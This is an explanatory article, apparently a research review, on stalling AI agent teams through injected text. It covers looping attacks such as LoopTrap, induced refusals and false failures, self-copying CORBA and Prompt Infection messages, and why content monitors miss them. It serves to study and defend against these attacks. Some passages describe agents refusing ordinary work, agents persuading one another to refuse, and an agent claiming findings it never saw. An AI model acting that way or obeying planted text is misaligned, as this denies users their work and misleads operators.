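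Zhang and colleagues mostly relied on the agents' own verdicts to decide whether a task had failed, and people checked a random sample. Those verdicts may be unreliable because the attack disrupts the agents' reasoning. The failure rate also doesn't measure how long the agents ran, so an agent that looped until it reached its cap counts the same as one that gave up immediately.

### Giving the agent a reason to continue

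The texts in *LoopTrap* give the agent a reason to think its work is incomplete, without ordering it to repeat anything. The agent then chooses the next steps itself. Xu and colleagues wrote ten kinds of text and sorted them into four families. The last column below shows the average of their results for each family.

| Family | What the text does | Steps compared with a normal run |
|---|---|---|
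| Progress signals | Claims that the work covers only part of the topic, adds further phases, or calls the work nearly complete | 2.3 times |
| Cognitive bias | Poses as an official requirement, points to the effort already spent, or cites what experts usually do | 2.4 times |
| Task structure | Demands a check of every check, or makes facts depend on each other in a circle | 2.1 times |
| Reward | Praises the work and encourages more, or awards a score below the target | 2.5 times |

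Step amplification, T′/T, measures how much an attack prolongs a task. T is the number of steps the agent normally takes, and T′ is the number it takes under attack. An agent that normally takes five steps but takes fifteen under attack has an amplification of 3.

The researchers drew 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to browse the web, handle files and combine what they find. They ran every kind of text on every question five times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. Software simulated the tools by generating plausible search results and web pages, so that a broken link or a login page couldn't affect the step count. On average, runs with the fixed texts took 2.33 times the normal number of steps.

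The effect is clearest with a very easy question. When asked for the largest ocean on Earth, GPT-4o normally searched once and answered in its second step. With injected instructions to verify the finding, then the verification method, then the verification of that method, it took eight steps. It looked up a scientific agency's data and checked how the agency measures oceans before giving the same answer, "Pacific".

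Xu and colleagues then built software that writes a text for a particular model and question, tests it, and revises it if it fails. With these adaptive texts, agents took an average of 3.57 times their normal number of steps, and 25 times at the peak. The team reported a 3.93-fold increase in tokens.

One question was which two capitals in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, lie farthest apart. GPT-4o normally took six steps to answer it, and a fixed injected text added only one. The adaptive text divided the question into phases and called for the distance between every pair of capitals, checked against several sources. The agent spent most of the run going from site to site looking for a distance table. It then gave up, calculated the distances from coordinates, and finished after 24 steps with the same answer.

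The comparison makes the adaptive text look a little better than it is. The fixed text in this example named the benchmark's internal number for the question and didn't mention ASEAN, so the agent had good reason to ignore it. When an ordinary language model wrote an attack for each question, without the special software, agents took 2.55 times the normal number of steps. The best fixed text for each model raised that only slightly, to 2.61 times, in the same test.

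*OTora* (2026) describes a related attack that lengthens an agent's reasoning and tool use while keeping the result correct. Xu and colleagues also assume an attacker who doesn't want to change the answer, but they didn't measure accuracy. In another of their examples, a question about a nuclear test with a given explosive force, GPT-4o answered "Bravo" after the fixed text and "Hercules" after the adaptive one. The simulated search results also differed between the two runs, so the attack may not have caused the change. Still, an agent that searches for longer has more chances to abandon a correct answer.

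### What does the 86.3% success rate count?

Xu and colleagues report that the adaptive texts succeeded in 86.3% of cases, counting any run with at least twice the normal number of steps as a success. The nuclear-test question normally took five steps, so the ten-step run counted. A run could count even if the agent eventually stopped, and in all three published case studies the agent finished and gave an answer.

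The rate therefore measures how prolonged the runs were. The abstract describes the danger as "unbounded computation", but the experiments limited the number of steps in each run, so they could not have demonstrated it. At the peak of 25 times the normal number of steps, a question that normally takes five steps would take 125.

The figure also reflects many attempts. The software had 20 rounds for each pair of model and question, with up to three tries per round, and a pair counted as a success if any try worked. The success rate had already reached 79% after five rounds. But an outsider who plants a passage on a web page gets one try and can't watch the result. To use the adaptive method, the attacker would have to rehearse on a similar agent and guess the question fairly closely. The 2.33 average for fixed texts is a better guide to what an unprepared attacker could expect.

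The results for individual models are multiples of the normal step count. The "best fixed text" for each model is whichever of the ten texts worked best on it in the first study.

| Model | Average fixed text | Best fixed text | Adaptive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 4.13 | 3.87 |
| Grok-4 | 3.36 | 4.37 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 2.45 | 4.22 |
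| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.74 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 2.34 | 4.31 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 2.80 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.61 |

On four of the eight models, the best fixed text did better in the first study than the adaptive texts did in the second. Across all eight models, the best fixed texts averaged 3.14 in the first study but only 2.61 when the researchers used them as a comparison in the second, on the same questions. The researchers don't explain the drop, and the estimated benefit of adapting the texts depends on which average is used as the baseline.

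Some of the numbers are also suspiciously regular. The text that poses as an official requirement did 1.15 times as well as the text about expert practice on all eight models. The ratio between the coverage text and the text with further phases stays between 1.18 and 1.19 on every model. Eight different models would be very unlikely to agree so closely if the researchers had measured each value separately. The token figures have the same problem, since all 48 equal the matching step figure times 1.10.

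The researchers may have smoothed the first set of values and estimated tokens from steps, but they don't report whether they did. An agent that rereads a growing context should use disproportionately more tokens as its run gets longer, so the true increase may well be larger than 3.93. Until someone repeats the experiment, the finding that such texts prolong runs deserves more confidence than any particular multiple.

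### Why do some tasks and models resist better?

The text that posed as an official requirement multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on mathematics and logic. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the agent can confirm that it has finished. It can check a sum by recalculating it from the same numbers, and once the results agree, a demand for further verification gives it nothing new to do. For a historical question, there is always another archive or biography to consult, and the agent can't prove that the next one would be useless.

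History was the most vulnerable category overall. Praise, for example, multiplied the number of steps there by 3.71. But the pattern has exceptions. General-knowledge questions were among the more resistant. Praise also had as little effect on science questions as the official requirement had on mathematics, although the paper elsewhere lists scientific research among the vulnerable, open-ended tasks.

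The published examples are all questions with one short answer, so even the most vulnerable ones have a natural end. A market analysis or a literature review has no natural end and might be easier to prolong. But a long report already takes many steps, so the same number of extra checks would increase the total by a smaller factor.

This kind of resistance still depends on the model's judgement. The agent stops because it finds its own check convincing, and different injected text might make it doubt that check. Xu and colleagues propose a separate, isolated module that compares the agent's claims about its progress with objective criteria, but they didn't build or test one.

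The most effective argument differed by model. GPT-4o ran longest when told it had not yet reached a coverage target, taking 4.57 times its normal number of steps. Official-sounding requirements worked best on Kimi K2 Thinking, at 2.80 times the normal number, while demands for endless checking made its runs slightly shorter than normal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most susceptible to reminders of the effort it had already put in. Because a text that traps one model may have no effect on another, the researchers designed their software to identify a model's weaknesses first.

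The paper is inconsistent about which models are most and least susceptible. One passage lists GPT-4o as the most susceptible and Gemini 3 Pro as the most resilient, but in the full results they are GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5. A model that resists fixed texts can still be vulnerable to adaptive ones. Gemini had one of the lowest averages in the first study but the highest against adaptive texts.

### A writer and a reviewer who never agree

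Xu and colleagues tested only single agents and leave teams to future work. They expect the problem to be worse in teams, because a compromised agent can put false progress signals directly into its partners' contexts. The following example is hypothetical and based on their single-agent results.

Suppose a team has a writer and a reviewer. The writer drafts a page on a town's flood defences, and the reviewer either approves it or returns it with comments. The program stops when the reviewer approves.

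1. The writer submits a draft with eight factual claims.
2. To check a date, the reviewer opens a local-history page. A planted passage there says that an account of this subject is complete only when two independent sources support every claim.
3. The reviewer returns the draft and asks for a second source for all eight claims.
4. The writer finds the sources. Some give slightly different figures or mention further floods, so the writer adds a sentence about each.
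5. The new sentences have only one source apiece, and the reviewer returns the draft again.

The reviewer applies a standard and the writer satisfies it, so neither agent is malfunctioning. Whether they finish depends on how many new claims each correction adds. If every two corrections add one new claim, the reviewer's requests fall from eight to four, two and one, and then the draft passes. If every correction adds one, the reviewer makes eight requests in every round and the exchange never ends on its own.

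The reviewer restates the planted passage's demand as an editorial comment, and the writer receives it as a normal request from a colleague, so the passage doesn't have to copy itself. Paraphrasing can damage a recursive blocking message, but it has little effect here because the standard still applies however it is worded.

A team that requires two agents to agree may multiply the delay. Suppose the run ends only when the writer considers the draft finished and the reviewer approves it in the same round. If each does so with a probability of 0.8, independently of the other and of earlier rounds, the expected number of rounds is

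1 / (0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.6.

If the planted text halves the reviewer's probability, the expected number of rounds doubles to 3.1. If it halves both agents' probabilities, the expected number is 6.25, four times the normal figure. Real agents don't decide independently, and a reviewer that has seen five drafts may relax or grow stricter. But the calculation shows that a modest effect on each agent can have a large effect on the pair. Code should limit the number of rounds, although Hou and colleagues found that limits can be missing or cover only part of the loop.

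A team can also be harder to stall than a single agent. If the reviewer sees only the user's request and the draft, it never reads the planted passage and may approve the draft at once. An experiment on a different problem suggests that a team's resistance depends on what its checker can see. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an attacker corrupted a worker agent, which then reported a false conclusion to an aggregator. The aggregators, five models from three companies, were wrong in about 95% to 98% of cases. When they also received the original source, their error rate dropped to zero, with the workers still corrupted.

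A reviewer needs a similar fixed standard to check work against, but in termination poisoning the source may itself contain the attack. It is safer to check the work against the user's request, or a list of requirements that someone wrote before any agent opened a web page. The reviewer can then reject the demand for two sources because it isn't in the request or the list.

Malla and Siby's delegation loop is the nearest test with a real team. Its invented survey was a false prerequisite much like those in *LoopTrap*. Malla and Siby also tested whether agents would notice the trick if they had to write out a plan before acting. On GPT-5.2, the attack crashed all 12 runs with planning and 10 of 12 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 crashed every time in both conditions, and GPT-5.4 crashed in six runs with planning and seven without. In the logs, planning sometimes made an agent more convinced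 that the invented task was required. Thinking more about whether a job is finished may not help if the agent starts from a false idea of the job. Because the runs crashed, we can't tell from them how long two agents would keep returning a draft.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a longer exchange between two agents that involved no planted text. A user who didn't own the agents told each of them to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and during it the agents started their own project, a protocol for coordinating agents. The same user had earlier asked one of them to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It found one recent change, waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. That task gave the agent a condition it could check, whereas every reply in the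 conversation contained a new question.

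## How can a refusal or a blocking message halt a team without a loop?

An attacker can stop a team's work without keeping any agent busy, by making one agent decline its part, report a failure that never happened, or wait for an approval that will never come. Every agent that needs that agent's output then has nothing to work on. Language models often refuse requests for good reasons, so one more refusal looks normal in a log. The attacker's text also doesn't have to copy itself to the other agents, as a recursive blocking message does.

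### One refusal in a four-stage pipeline

Suppose the team that writes about a town's flood defences is now a pipeline of four agents: a researcher, a fact-checker, a writer and an editor. Each normally makes six model calls, so the page takes 24.

1. The researcher sends the fact-checker ten findings, each with a link to its source.
2. The fact-checker opens the first link. A planted passage there claims that the subject is too sensitive to discuss, and the fact-checker replies that it can't help. The program takes this reply as a final answer and starts the next stage.
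3. The writer receives an apology where it expected ten verified findings. It replies that it has no material.
4. The editor finds nothing to edit and returns the writer's reply to the user.

The researcher made six calls, the fact-checker two, and the writer and editor one each. That total of ten is less than half the usual number, so the team never reaches a cap on steps or spending.

At the third step, the writer might instead ignore the apology and write the page from what its model learned in training. The user would then get an unchecked page with no sign that a stage had failed. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents typically accept flawed input that a human colleague might question.

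Agents also drop out without being attacked. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 456 recorded runs in which agents failed to communicate or deliberate properly. In 186 of them, or 41%, an agent contributed little or nothing, for example by abstaining, sending a blank message or repeating other agents. Operators therefore can't treat every silent agent as evidence of an attack.

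### Giving the task to another agent

A team with a planner can continue after a refusal, because the planner can see the refusal and give the findings to a second fact-checker. Let r be the probability that an agent refuses after reading the planted passage. A fixed pipeline gets past the second stage with probability 1 − r. Adding one substitute that decides independently raises this to 1 − r². If r is 0.8, the probability rises from 20% to 36%.

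Even that is optimistic if the substitute runs on the same model and opens the same page, since the passage will probably have the same effect again. It would be better to drop the page, because the researcher's other nine findings don't depend on it and are still good. *Dittany* (2026), which proposes a way to repair failed team runs, describes this pattern, in which one chain of dependent steps is spoiled while other agents' results remain usable. The fact-checker can make such a repair easier by reporting on each finding separately.

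Working around a failed stage isn't always right, though. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) considers a company's agent that scans files before it uploads them. An attacker uses up the scanner's shared request allowance, so the scan fails while the upload service still works. The agent should use an equivalent scanner if it has one, and stop if no safe route remains. The same rule applies to the planner. If it sent the unverified findings straight to the writer, the user would get a page, but the attacker would have succeeded in removing the fact-check.

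### How planted text produces a refusal

Rehberger describes demonstrations on real products. In one, instructions hidden in an email made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it. A similar one targeted the email summaries in Apple Intelligence. The damage is small, because the user can still read the email.

A refusal in ChatGPT could last much longer. In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory, and the program adds its contents to the context of later conversations. The user didn't have to confirm new entries, so injected text could store an instruction to refuse all further answers. Starting a new conversation wouldn't help, because the program would load the same instruction again. A team whose agents share a memory could have this problem too, though false records planted in memory had no effect on the agents in *Breaking Agents*.

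Rehberger notes that Microsoft fixed a data leak in Copilot in July 2024, but he mentions no fix for any of the three refusals. His account ends that year, so it can't show whether current versions still behave this way. The precautions he recommends include not letting models use tools without a person's involvement. A confirmation step would have given the ChatGPT user a chance to reject the planted memory.

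An attacker can also suppress the answer to one particular question. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document collection for passages that resemble the question and gives them to the model. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single "blocker" document to such a collection. It opened with the target question, so the program returned it for that question more than 97% of the time and never for a different one. The rest of the document steered the model towards a refusal, using either a plain instruction or text that an automated search had optimised.

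The optimised documents made six small open models refuse between 28% and 73% of the questions they had previously answered. Producing one document took an average of about 160 rounds of 32 trial versions, or some 5,000 queries to the target. A plain instruction needed no optimisation and blocked up to 90% of questions in some settings.

The optimised documents blocked at most 13% of questions on eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When users phrased the question differently, the success rate on the original models fell to 16% or less. All these models are now old, and Shafran and colleagues tested single question-answering systems, not teams.

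Shafran and colleagues note that a refusal is harder to expose than a wrong answer because it leaves nothing to fact-check. They also compared three models of similar size and found that Llama 2, which had the best overall trustworthiness score, was the easiest to block. Training a model to avoid unsafe answers may make it more likely to refuse in general, although three models are too few to establish this.

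The refusal may also come from a safety filter, a separate model that classifies each request as safe or unsafe. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) looked for text that makes a filter block harmless requests, the reverse of a jailbreak. About 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests. They found the characters using the filter's parameters, which are public. An attacker must also insert the characters into the template that the victim's software adds to every request, which is harder than planting a web page.

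They tested requests from users, not messages between agents. But if a team's program filters every message, and the agents keep quoting a passage that triggers the filter, it might block each message that contains the passage, even though every agent is willing to work. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that a safety checker shared by all the agents can also hold up the whole team if it becomes slow.

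### False failures and approvals that never come

In *Bounded Autonomy*, the false timeout errors included an instruction to retry, which created extra work. A false error can also make an agent give up. The closest evidence for this comes from an experiment without an attacker. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the passages that answered a question from a Wikipedia search index. The search tool then either returned irrelevant passages, as search tools normally do, or reported that it had found nothing reliable.

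| Model | Gave up after irrelevant passages | Gave up after the failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Search-R1, a small model trained to search | 0% | under 1% |

Qwen3-32B gave up on almost every question, usually after one search. Haiku gave up on 57% of questions, and on 81% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown".

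The message in this experiment was true, but an attacker would send it when the answer is available, and an agent has little way to tell the difference. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried automatic detectors, which sometimes reported a failure for questions the index could answer. They warn that each such mistake makes an obedient agent miss the answer. A forged message would probably have the same effect.

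Sonnet and Opus would be harder to halt this way, but their output could still be wrong. After the failure message, they answered from memory and were right in 39% of cases, while 43% of their answers were wrong or hedged. In the pipeline, the writer would receive these findings and keep working, with no indication that they were unchecked. Search-R1 searched more often, then frequently reported finding something it had never seen.

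A request for approval can stop a team even more quietly. Suppose a planted passage convinces the fact-checker that the town's archivist must approve any use of a document. The fact-checker asks for approval and reports that it is waiting. If the program takes this report as a final answer, the next stage starts with nothing to work from. If the program pauses until the approval arrives, the pipeline stops, using no tokens and producing no error. Many teams need a person's approval for certain steps, so a pending request isn't suspicious in itself. None of these experiments tested this attack, and how often it would work is unknown.

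### Refusals in teams with an intercepted agent

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of refusals in teams. The attacker can intercept and change the messages that one agent receives, but can't tamper with the other agents or their tools. The attacker uses a language model to read each incoming message and write an instruction for the victim, for instance telling it that the question is risky and it should not assist. After every exchange, the model checks how well the last instruction worked and writes a better one.

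The researchers built teams in AutoGen and CAMEL, mostly on GPT-4o, and gave them biology and physics questions and two sets of programming problems. An attack succeeded if the team's final output was a refusal. *To trust or not to trust* (2025), which reran the attack to test a defence, uses the same measure. With four communication structures, this made 32 settings, and success rates ranged from 63.8% to 99.3%. Averaging over tasks and frameworks gives this comparison:

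| Structure | Who gives the final answer | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | The last agent | 91.8% | 84.5–99.3% |
| Three agents who all write to each other | A judge that reads the whole discussion | 90.5% | 74.8–97.1% |
| Tree with two parents and four children | The parents, after a discussion | 82.8% | 69.5–93.7% |
| Four agents with random links | A judge that reads the whole discussion | 77.7% | 63.8–96.3% |

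The attack did not need very persuasive wording. He and colleagues wrote three versions of the attacker's prompt for the biology questions, and even the weakest succeeded in 71% to 82% of cases. They think refusals are easy to induce because refusing is simpler than following a specific instruction. Their results support this only for the science questions, where the refusal attack outperformed, in all 16 settings, an attack that dictated a specific output. On the programming problems, it did worse in 15 of 16 settings.

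These figures, like those for the adaptive texts in *LoopTrap*, probably overstate what an outsider could achieve without watching the team and revising the text. The paper also gives two success rates for what appears to be the same setting, 95.8% in one table and 82.4% in another, so small differences deserve little weight. He and colleagues also attacked two existing software-development systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, but only to make them produce a specific output. How easily those systems can be made to refuse remains untested.

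### Do refusals spread by themselves?

In the chain, each agent's dependence on the one before it could be enough to explain the result. Only the first agent receives the question, and the third sees only what the second sends. If the second agent sends a refusal, the third may never receive the question.

Dependency can't explain the result for the three agents who all write to each other, because the first and third agents can discuss the question without the victim, and the judge reads their messages too. These teams still refused about 90% of the time, so the judge, the other agents or both must have accepted the case for refusing. But the attacker's prompts told the victim to urge its colleagues to refuse, so the experiment shows that agents can talk each other into refusing. It doesn't show that a plain "I can't help" spreads. Because He and colleagues counted only final outputs, their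 figures don't show how many agents refused.

Beliefs spread between agents, and *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that a belief is harder to remove from a group than to prevent. If refusals worked the same way, removing the planted page might not get a stalled team working again. But the study tested beliefs, not decisions to stop work.

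None of these studies isolates the effect of a plain refusal on agents that could carry on without the agent that refused. A simple experiment could do this by giving each agent a separate task, making one of them refuse without arguing for it, and letting the others read its message. A second run would replace the refusal with a blank message. If the other agents refuse more often in the first run, refusals spread by themselves.

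## How does stalling a team differ from hijacking it?

An attacker could use the web page that stalls the flood-defence team to hijack it instead. After the researcher reads the page, a hijacking succeeds only if an agent does one particular thing, such as send a file to an outside address, whereas a stall succeeds if the agents don't finish their work.

| | Hijacking | Stalling |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | An agent with the right tool and permission | Any channel through which an agent reads text |
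| How far the text must travel | To the agent with that tool | Sometimes no further than the entry agent |
| How long the effect must last | Often a single action | Until someone intervenes or the money runs out |
| What the operator notices | Perhaps nothing | A missing page, a late one or a large bill |
| What counts as success | One specific action | No useful result, or a much more expensive one |

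### Permissions limit theft but not messages

To steal the town's contact list, the attacker needs an agent that can read the list and one that can send data out. An operator can make the theft much harder by withholding those abilities from agents that don't need them. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this principle of least privilege among the standard protections, along with human approval for high-stakes actions.

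Restricting tools and requiring approval do little against a stall. The writer agent can send the planner the same message ten times without any special tool, and nobody would require approval for an ordinary message. The operator can limit how far a self-copying message spreads by removing links that the team doesn't use, but the agents still have to talk to each other. Digital signatures don't help either, because they prove only that the writer sent a message, and a blocked writer really did send it.

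### A self-copying message that steals data

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), which appeared four months before *CORBA*, described a self-copying message designed to hijack agents. The message had four parts: text that made an agent drop its instructions, tasks suited to different agents' roles, a shared note for collecting data, and a request to copy everything to the next agent.

To steal data, the message had to get at least three agents to cooperate. One agent read it in a document, email or web page. Another, with access to a file of invented personal details, added them to a note. A coding agent then wrote a request to send the note to the attacker. If any of these agents failed to do its step, the attacker got no data.

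Lee and Tiwari compared a self-copying message with one that instructed the second agent but didn't copy itself. When all the agents shared a full message history, copying raised the success rate of scams, false content and malicious links by about 14% on GPT-4o and roughly tripled it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But for data theft with more than three agents, the message without copying did slightly better, perhaps because reproducing a long text made a complicated job harder. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying message did about 20% worse than it did with the full history, and the message without copying rarely got past the second agent.

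GPT-4o ignored the attack more often than GPT-3.5 but carried it out more accurately when it did comply. Many attacks on GPT-3.5 failed because an agent did nothing or produced an error. Such failures prevent theft, but many of them would have been successes for an attacker who wanted to stop the work. Lee and Tiwari mention denial of service as a possible goal but didn't test it.

Later work suggests that attacks still have difficulty spreading from one agent to the next. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), instructions hidden in an outside service's response succeeded 44% of the time against the coding agent that read the response directly, while injections passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an idea soon died out without clear instructions to pass it on, but some agents refused because they recognised such instructions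 as a sign of self-propagating text. An attacker who can stall a team without needing agents to pass the attack on avoids this problem.

### How far does the text have to travel?

Suppose that six agents form a chain, the planted text enters at one end, and each agent copies it to the next with probability 0.8. If the only agent with the tool the hijacker needs is four hops away, the text gets there with probability

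0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

That agent must then also obey. If it does so with probability 0.8, the hijacking succeeds 33% of the time.

A blocking message takes an agent out of action at every hop. The average share of blocked agents in the same chain is

(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) / 6 ≈ 0.61.

At the same rate of copying, a hijacker has a 41% chance of reaching the right agent, while a staller blocks 61% of the team on average. If the text stops one hop short of the tool, a hijacking attack fails, but a stalling attack has already stopped four agents from working.

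The gap grows as agents become less likely to copy the text. If each agent copied it with probability 0.31, the text would travel four hops less than 1% of the time, but an average of 24% of agents would still be blocked. Most of that 24% is the entry agent, which makes up 17% of the team. These figures are only an illustration, because the 31% in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* is a success rate for whole attacks, not single hops.

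In a strict pipeline, one blocked agent may be enough to stall the team. If the entry agent copies the attack text to the next agent with probability 0.8, the text goes no further in 20% of cases, but the user still gets no page if the entry agent stops doing its own job.

A hijacker can avoid having to pass an attack through several agents by starting with one that has the needed tool. For example, if a coding agent both reads web pages and runs commands, the attack doesn't have to reach another agent. Stalling has no shorter path in that case, but it still doesn't depend on any particular tool.

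### How long does the effect last?

An agent can leak data in a single request. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises detectors that act only after an agent has produced its output, because finding the responsible agent doesn't recover the data. Late detection is much more useful against a stall. An operator who stops a looping team after ten minutes loses ten minutes of work and the tokens already used, but can still save the rest of the budget and run the task again.

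Cleaning up can be harder, though, because the text may have spread to other agents' contexts. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with attacks that spread wrong answers or misuse of tools. It distinguishes the agents an attacker controls from the infected agents, which the attacker's agents have persuaded. Treating only the attacker's agents left the attack success rate after three rounds 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than treating the infected agents too. If the same holds for a blocking message, restarting the researcher agent won't be enough while the planner still has a copy of the message in its context.

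A stall might also make a hijacking possible. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou and colleagues slowed down the agents' shared safety checker. One poisoned agent used more than 12 minutes of the checker's time, and the others waited about two minutes each. Some systems let messages through when the checker times out, so an ordinary injection could then get past it. The paper calls this a plausible consequence but does not demonstrate it.

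### What does the operator notice?

After a successful hijacking, the user may still receive an accurate page on time, with no sign of the theft. An attacker can fully compromise an agent without disturbing the usual measures of system health, according to *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*. In Lee and Tiwari's scam and malware attacks, the last agent left out the copying instructions, so the user saw the malicious link but not the text behind it. Hiding the attack text matters less in a stall, because the work has already stopped by the time anyone reads the log.

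The operator of a stalled team will usually notice that something is wrong but may not suspect an attack, because a refusal looks like caution and a loop looks like a bug. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) found signs of looping in 56 runs of teams that nobody was attacking. Restarting a looping team is reasonable, but if a page planted by an attacker caused the loop, the researcher agent will open that page again.

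### What counts as success?

Measures designed for hijacking can miss a stall entirely. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing the security of agent teams, give each agent a score Cᵢ of 0 if it refuses the attack, 0.5 if it plans harmful steps and 1 if it carries them out. The attack succeeds if

max Cᵢ = 1,

which means that one harmful agent is enough. The CORBA experiments instead used the proportion of blocked agents. If the attack controls one agent out of six, that is complete success for a data thief but only 17% on the CORBA measure. In a pipeline, the same 17% could mean that the user gets nothing.

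*ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that spread between agents, has a separate category for disruption, defined as lowering the team's rate of task success. This is closer to what the operator of a stalled team experiences, but it doesn't distinguish teams that produce nothing from teams that produce wrong answers. It also leaves out teams that finish their task but take ten times the normal number of steps.

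It can be unclear whether a hijacking succeeded, too. Morris-II, an early self-copying attack on email assistants, made them attach private details to outgoing messages. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), those details went to other users along the chain, not necessarily to the attacker. The attack broke confidentiality, but an attacker who wanted the data might not have received it.

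### Why did content filters miss CORBA?

A content filter usually judges whether a text is dangerous. In *CORBA*, Zhou and colleagues tested two such filters. A judge read the attack message by itself, a monitor read the record of the agents' conversation, and each gave a danger score from 0 to 1. The researchers tried six models in each role and compared the CORBA attack with ordinary messages and with the older attack that asks agents to repeat their last action.

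| Check | Ordinary messages | CORBA | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.004–0.006 | 0.004–0.13 | 0.08–0.33 |
| Monitor | 0.005 | 0.07–0.23 | 0.42–0.79 |

Two of the six judges rated CORBA almost exactly like ordinary text, but the monitors did better than the paper suggests. The paper describes their results as an interception success rate below 0.25, although the prompt asked for a danger score. The share of messages a monitor stops depends on the threshold, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that it stopped one message in five. Even the lowest monitor score for CORBA was 14 times the score for ordinary conversation, so a threshold of 0.05 would separate the average scores for CORBA and ordinary conversation for all six models. It's unclear whether that threshold would work in practice, because the paper doesn't show how much individual scores varied or how often each threshold would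 cause false alarms.

All six models also gave CORBA a higher score as monitors than as judges. One likely reason is that a conversation shows the same request passing from agent to agent, which a single message can't. But the two prompts were worded differently, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

More importantly, both prompts covered violence, pornography and general safety hazards, and their examples of safe text were small talk about the weather and an exam. Neither prompt covered whether the agents were repeating themselves or making progress. A polite request to forward a sentence contains no violence, so a low score is reasonable under these prompts. The tests show that checking for harmful content doesn't identify a stalling attack, but they don't show that detection is impossible.

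The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a language model finds a text. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens a probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ].

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. High perplexity can expose the gibberish that automated searches sometimes produce as attack text. CORBA is ordinary English, and its perplexity was close to that of normal text on all three models tested:

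| Model | Normal text | CORBA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.934 | 1.952 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.740 | 1.743 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.705 | 1.707 |

The largest difference is about 1%. Repetition generally makes text easier to predict, so a transcript full of copies should have unusually low perplexity. A filter that rejects only high perplexity would let it through.

### Checking for repetition and missing work

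*SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent teams, points out that a defence can't reliably detect a failure if it doesn't observe the relevant interaction. A filter that reads one message at a time has this problem with CORBA, because the fiftieth copy of the message is identical to the first.

A program could compare each message with earlier ones and raise an alarm at the fifth copy. If the message entered at one end of the six-agent chain from the CORBA example, the alarm would sound in the third turn, with half the team blocked. If it entered at the centre of the star, the alarm would sound in the first turn. This check doesn't use a language model, so injected text can't instruct it not to raise the alarm.

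But healthy agents repeat themselves too, especially in short messages such as "approved", and an attacker could ask each agent to reword its copy. Termination poisoning may produce no copies, since each search and each draft is different. A refusal may appear only once, so to catch it a program would have to check whether each stage delivered what the next one needs. For example, if the writer should receive ten verified findings, code can count them.

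Some agent software already checks for repetition. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes the StuckDetector in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, as the most advanced such check in current production frameworks. The detector uses fixed rules to recognise five patterns of stagnation. The paper argues that such rules can't detect subtler loops, where an agent's reasoning goes in circles without an obvious pattern in the text.

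*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation* tested a wider set of warnings, including loops, nearly identical searches and steps that added little information. Its tasks came in three levels. Among failed runs that triggered a warning, teams had used only about half their tokens or less when the first warning came:

| Task level | Tokens used after the first warning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 63.8% |
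| 3 | 46.8% |

In a pilot on ten level-2 tasks, the program responded to loop warnings by having the agent vary its search, and eight runs ended with a usable answer. Varying the search could backfire under termination poisoning, where the attacker wants the agent to consult more sources. If the agent has already answered the question, stopping the run or asking a person would be safer. The pilot was too small to show how much the warnings saved, and none of the runs involved an attacker.

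### Detectors that use the communication graph

Another group of detectors compares the behaviour of agents across the team. *G-Safeguard* (2025) finds agents under attack using a graph neural network, a model that combines information about each agent with information about its neighbours. It then cuts those agents' links to the rest of the team. This can stop a self-copying message from spreading, but in a pipeline it can also complete the stall by removing a stage that the other agents need.

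The system in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each agent an anomaly score and, in its main tests, labels the three with the highest scores as attackers. This suits an experiment with a known number of attackers, but it would be less useful if a blocking message had reached all eight agents in a team, or if only one agent were refusing to work.

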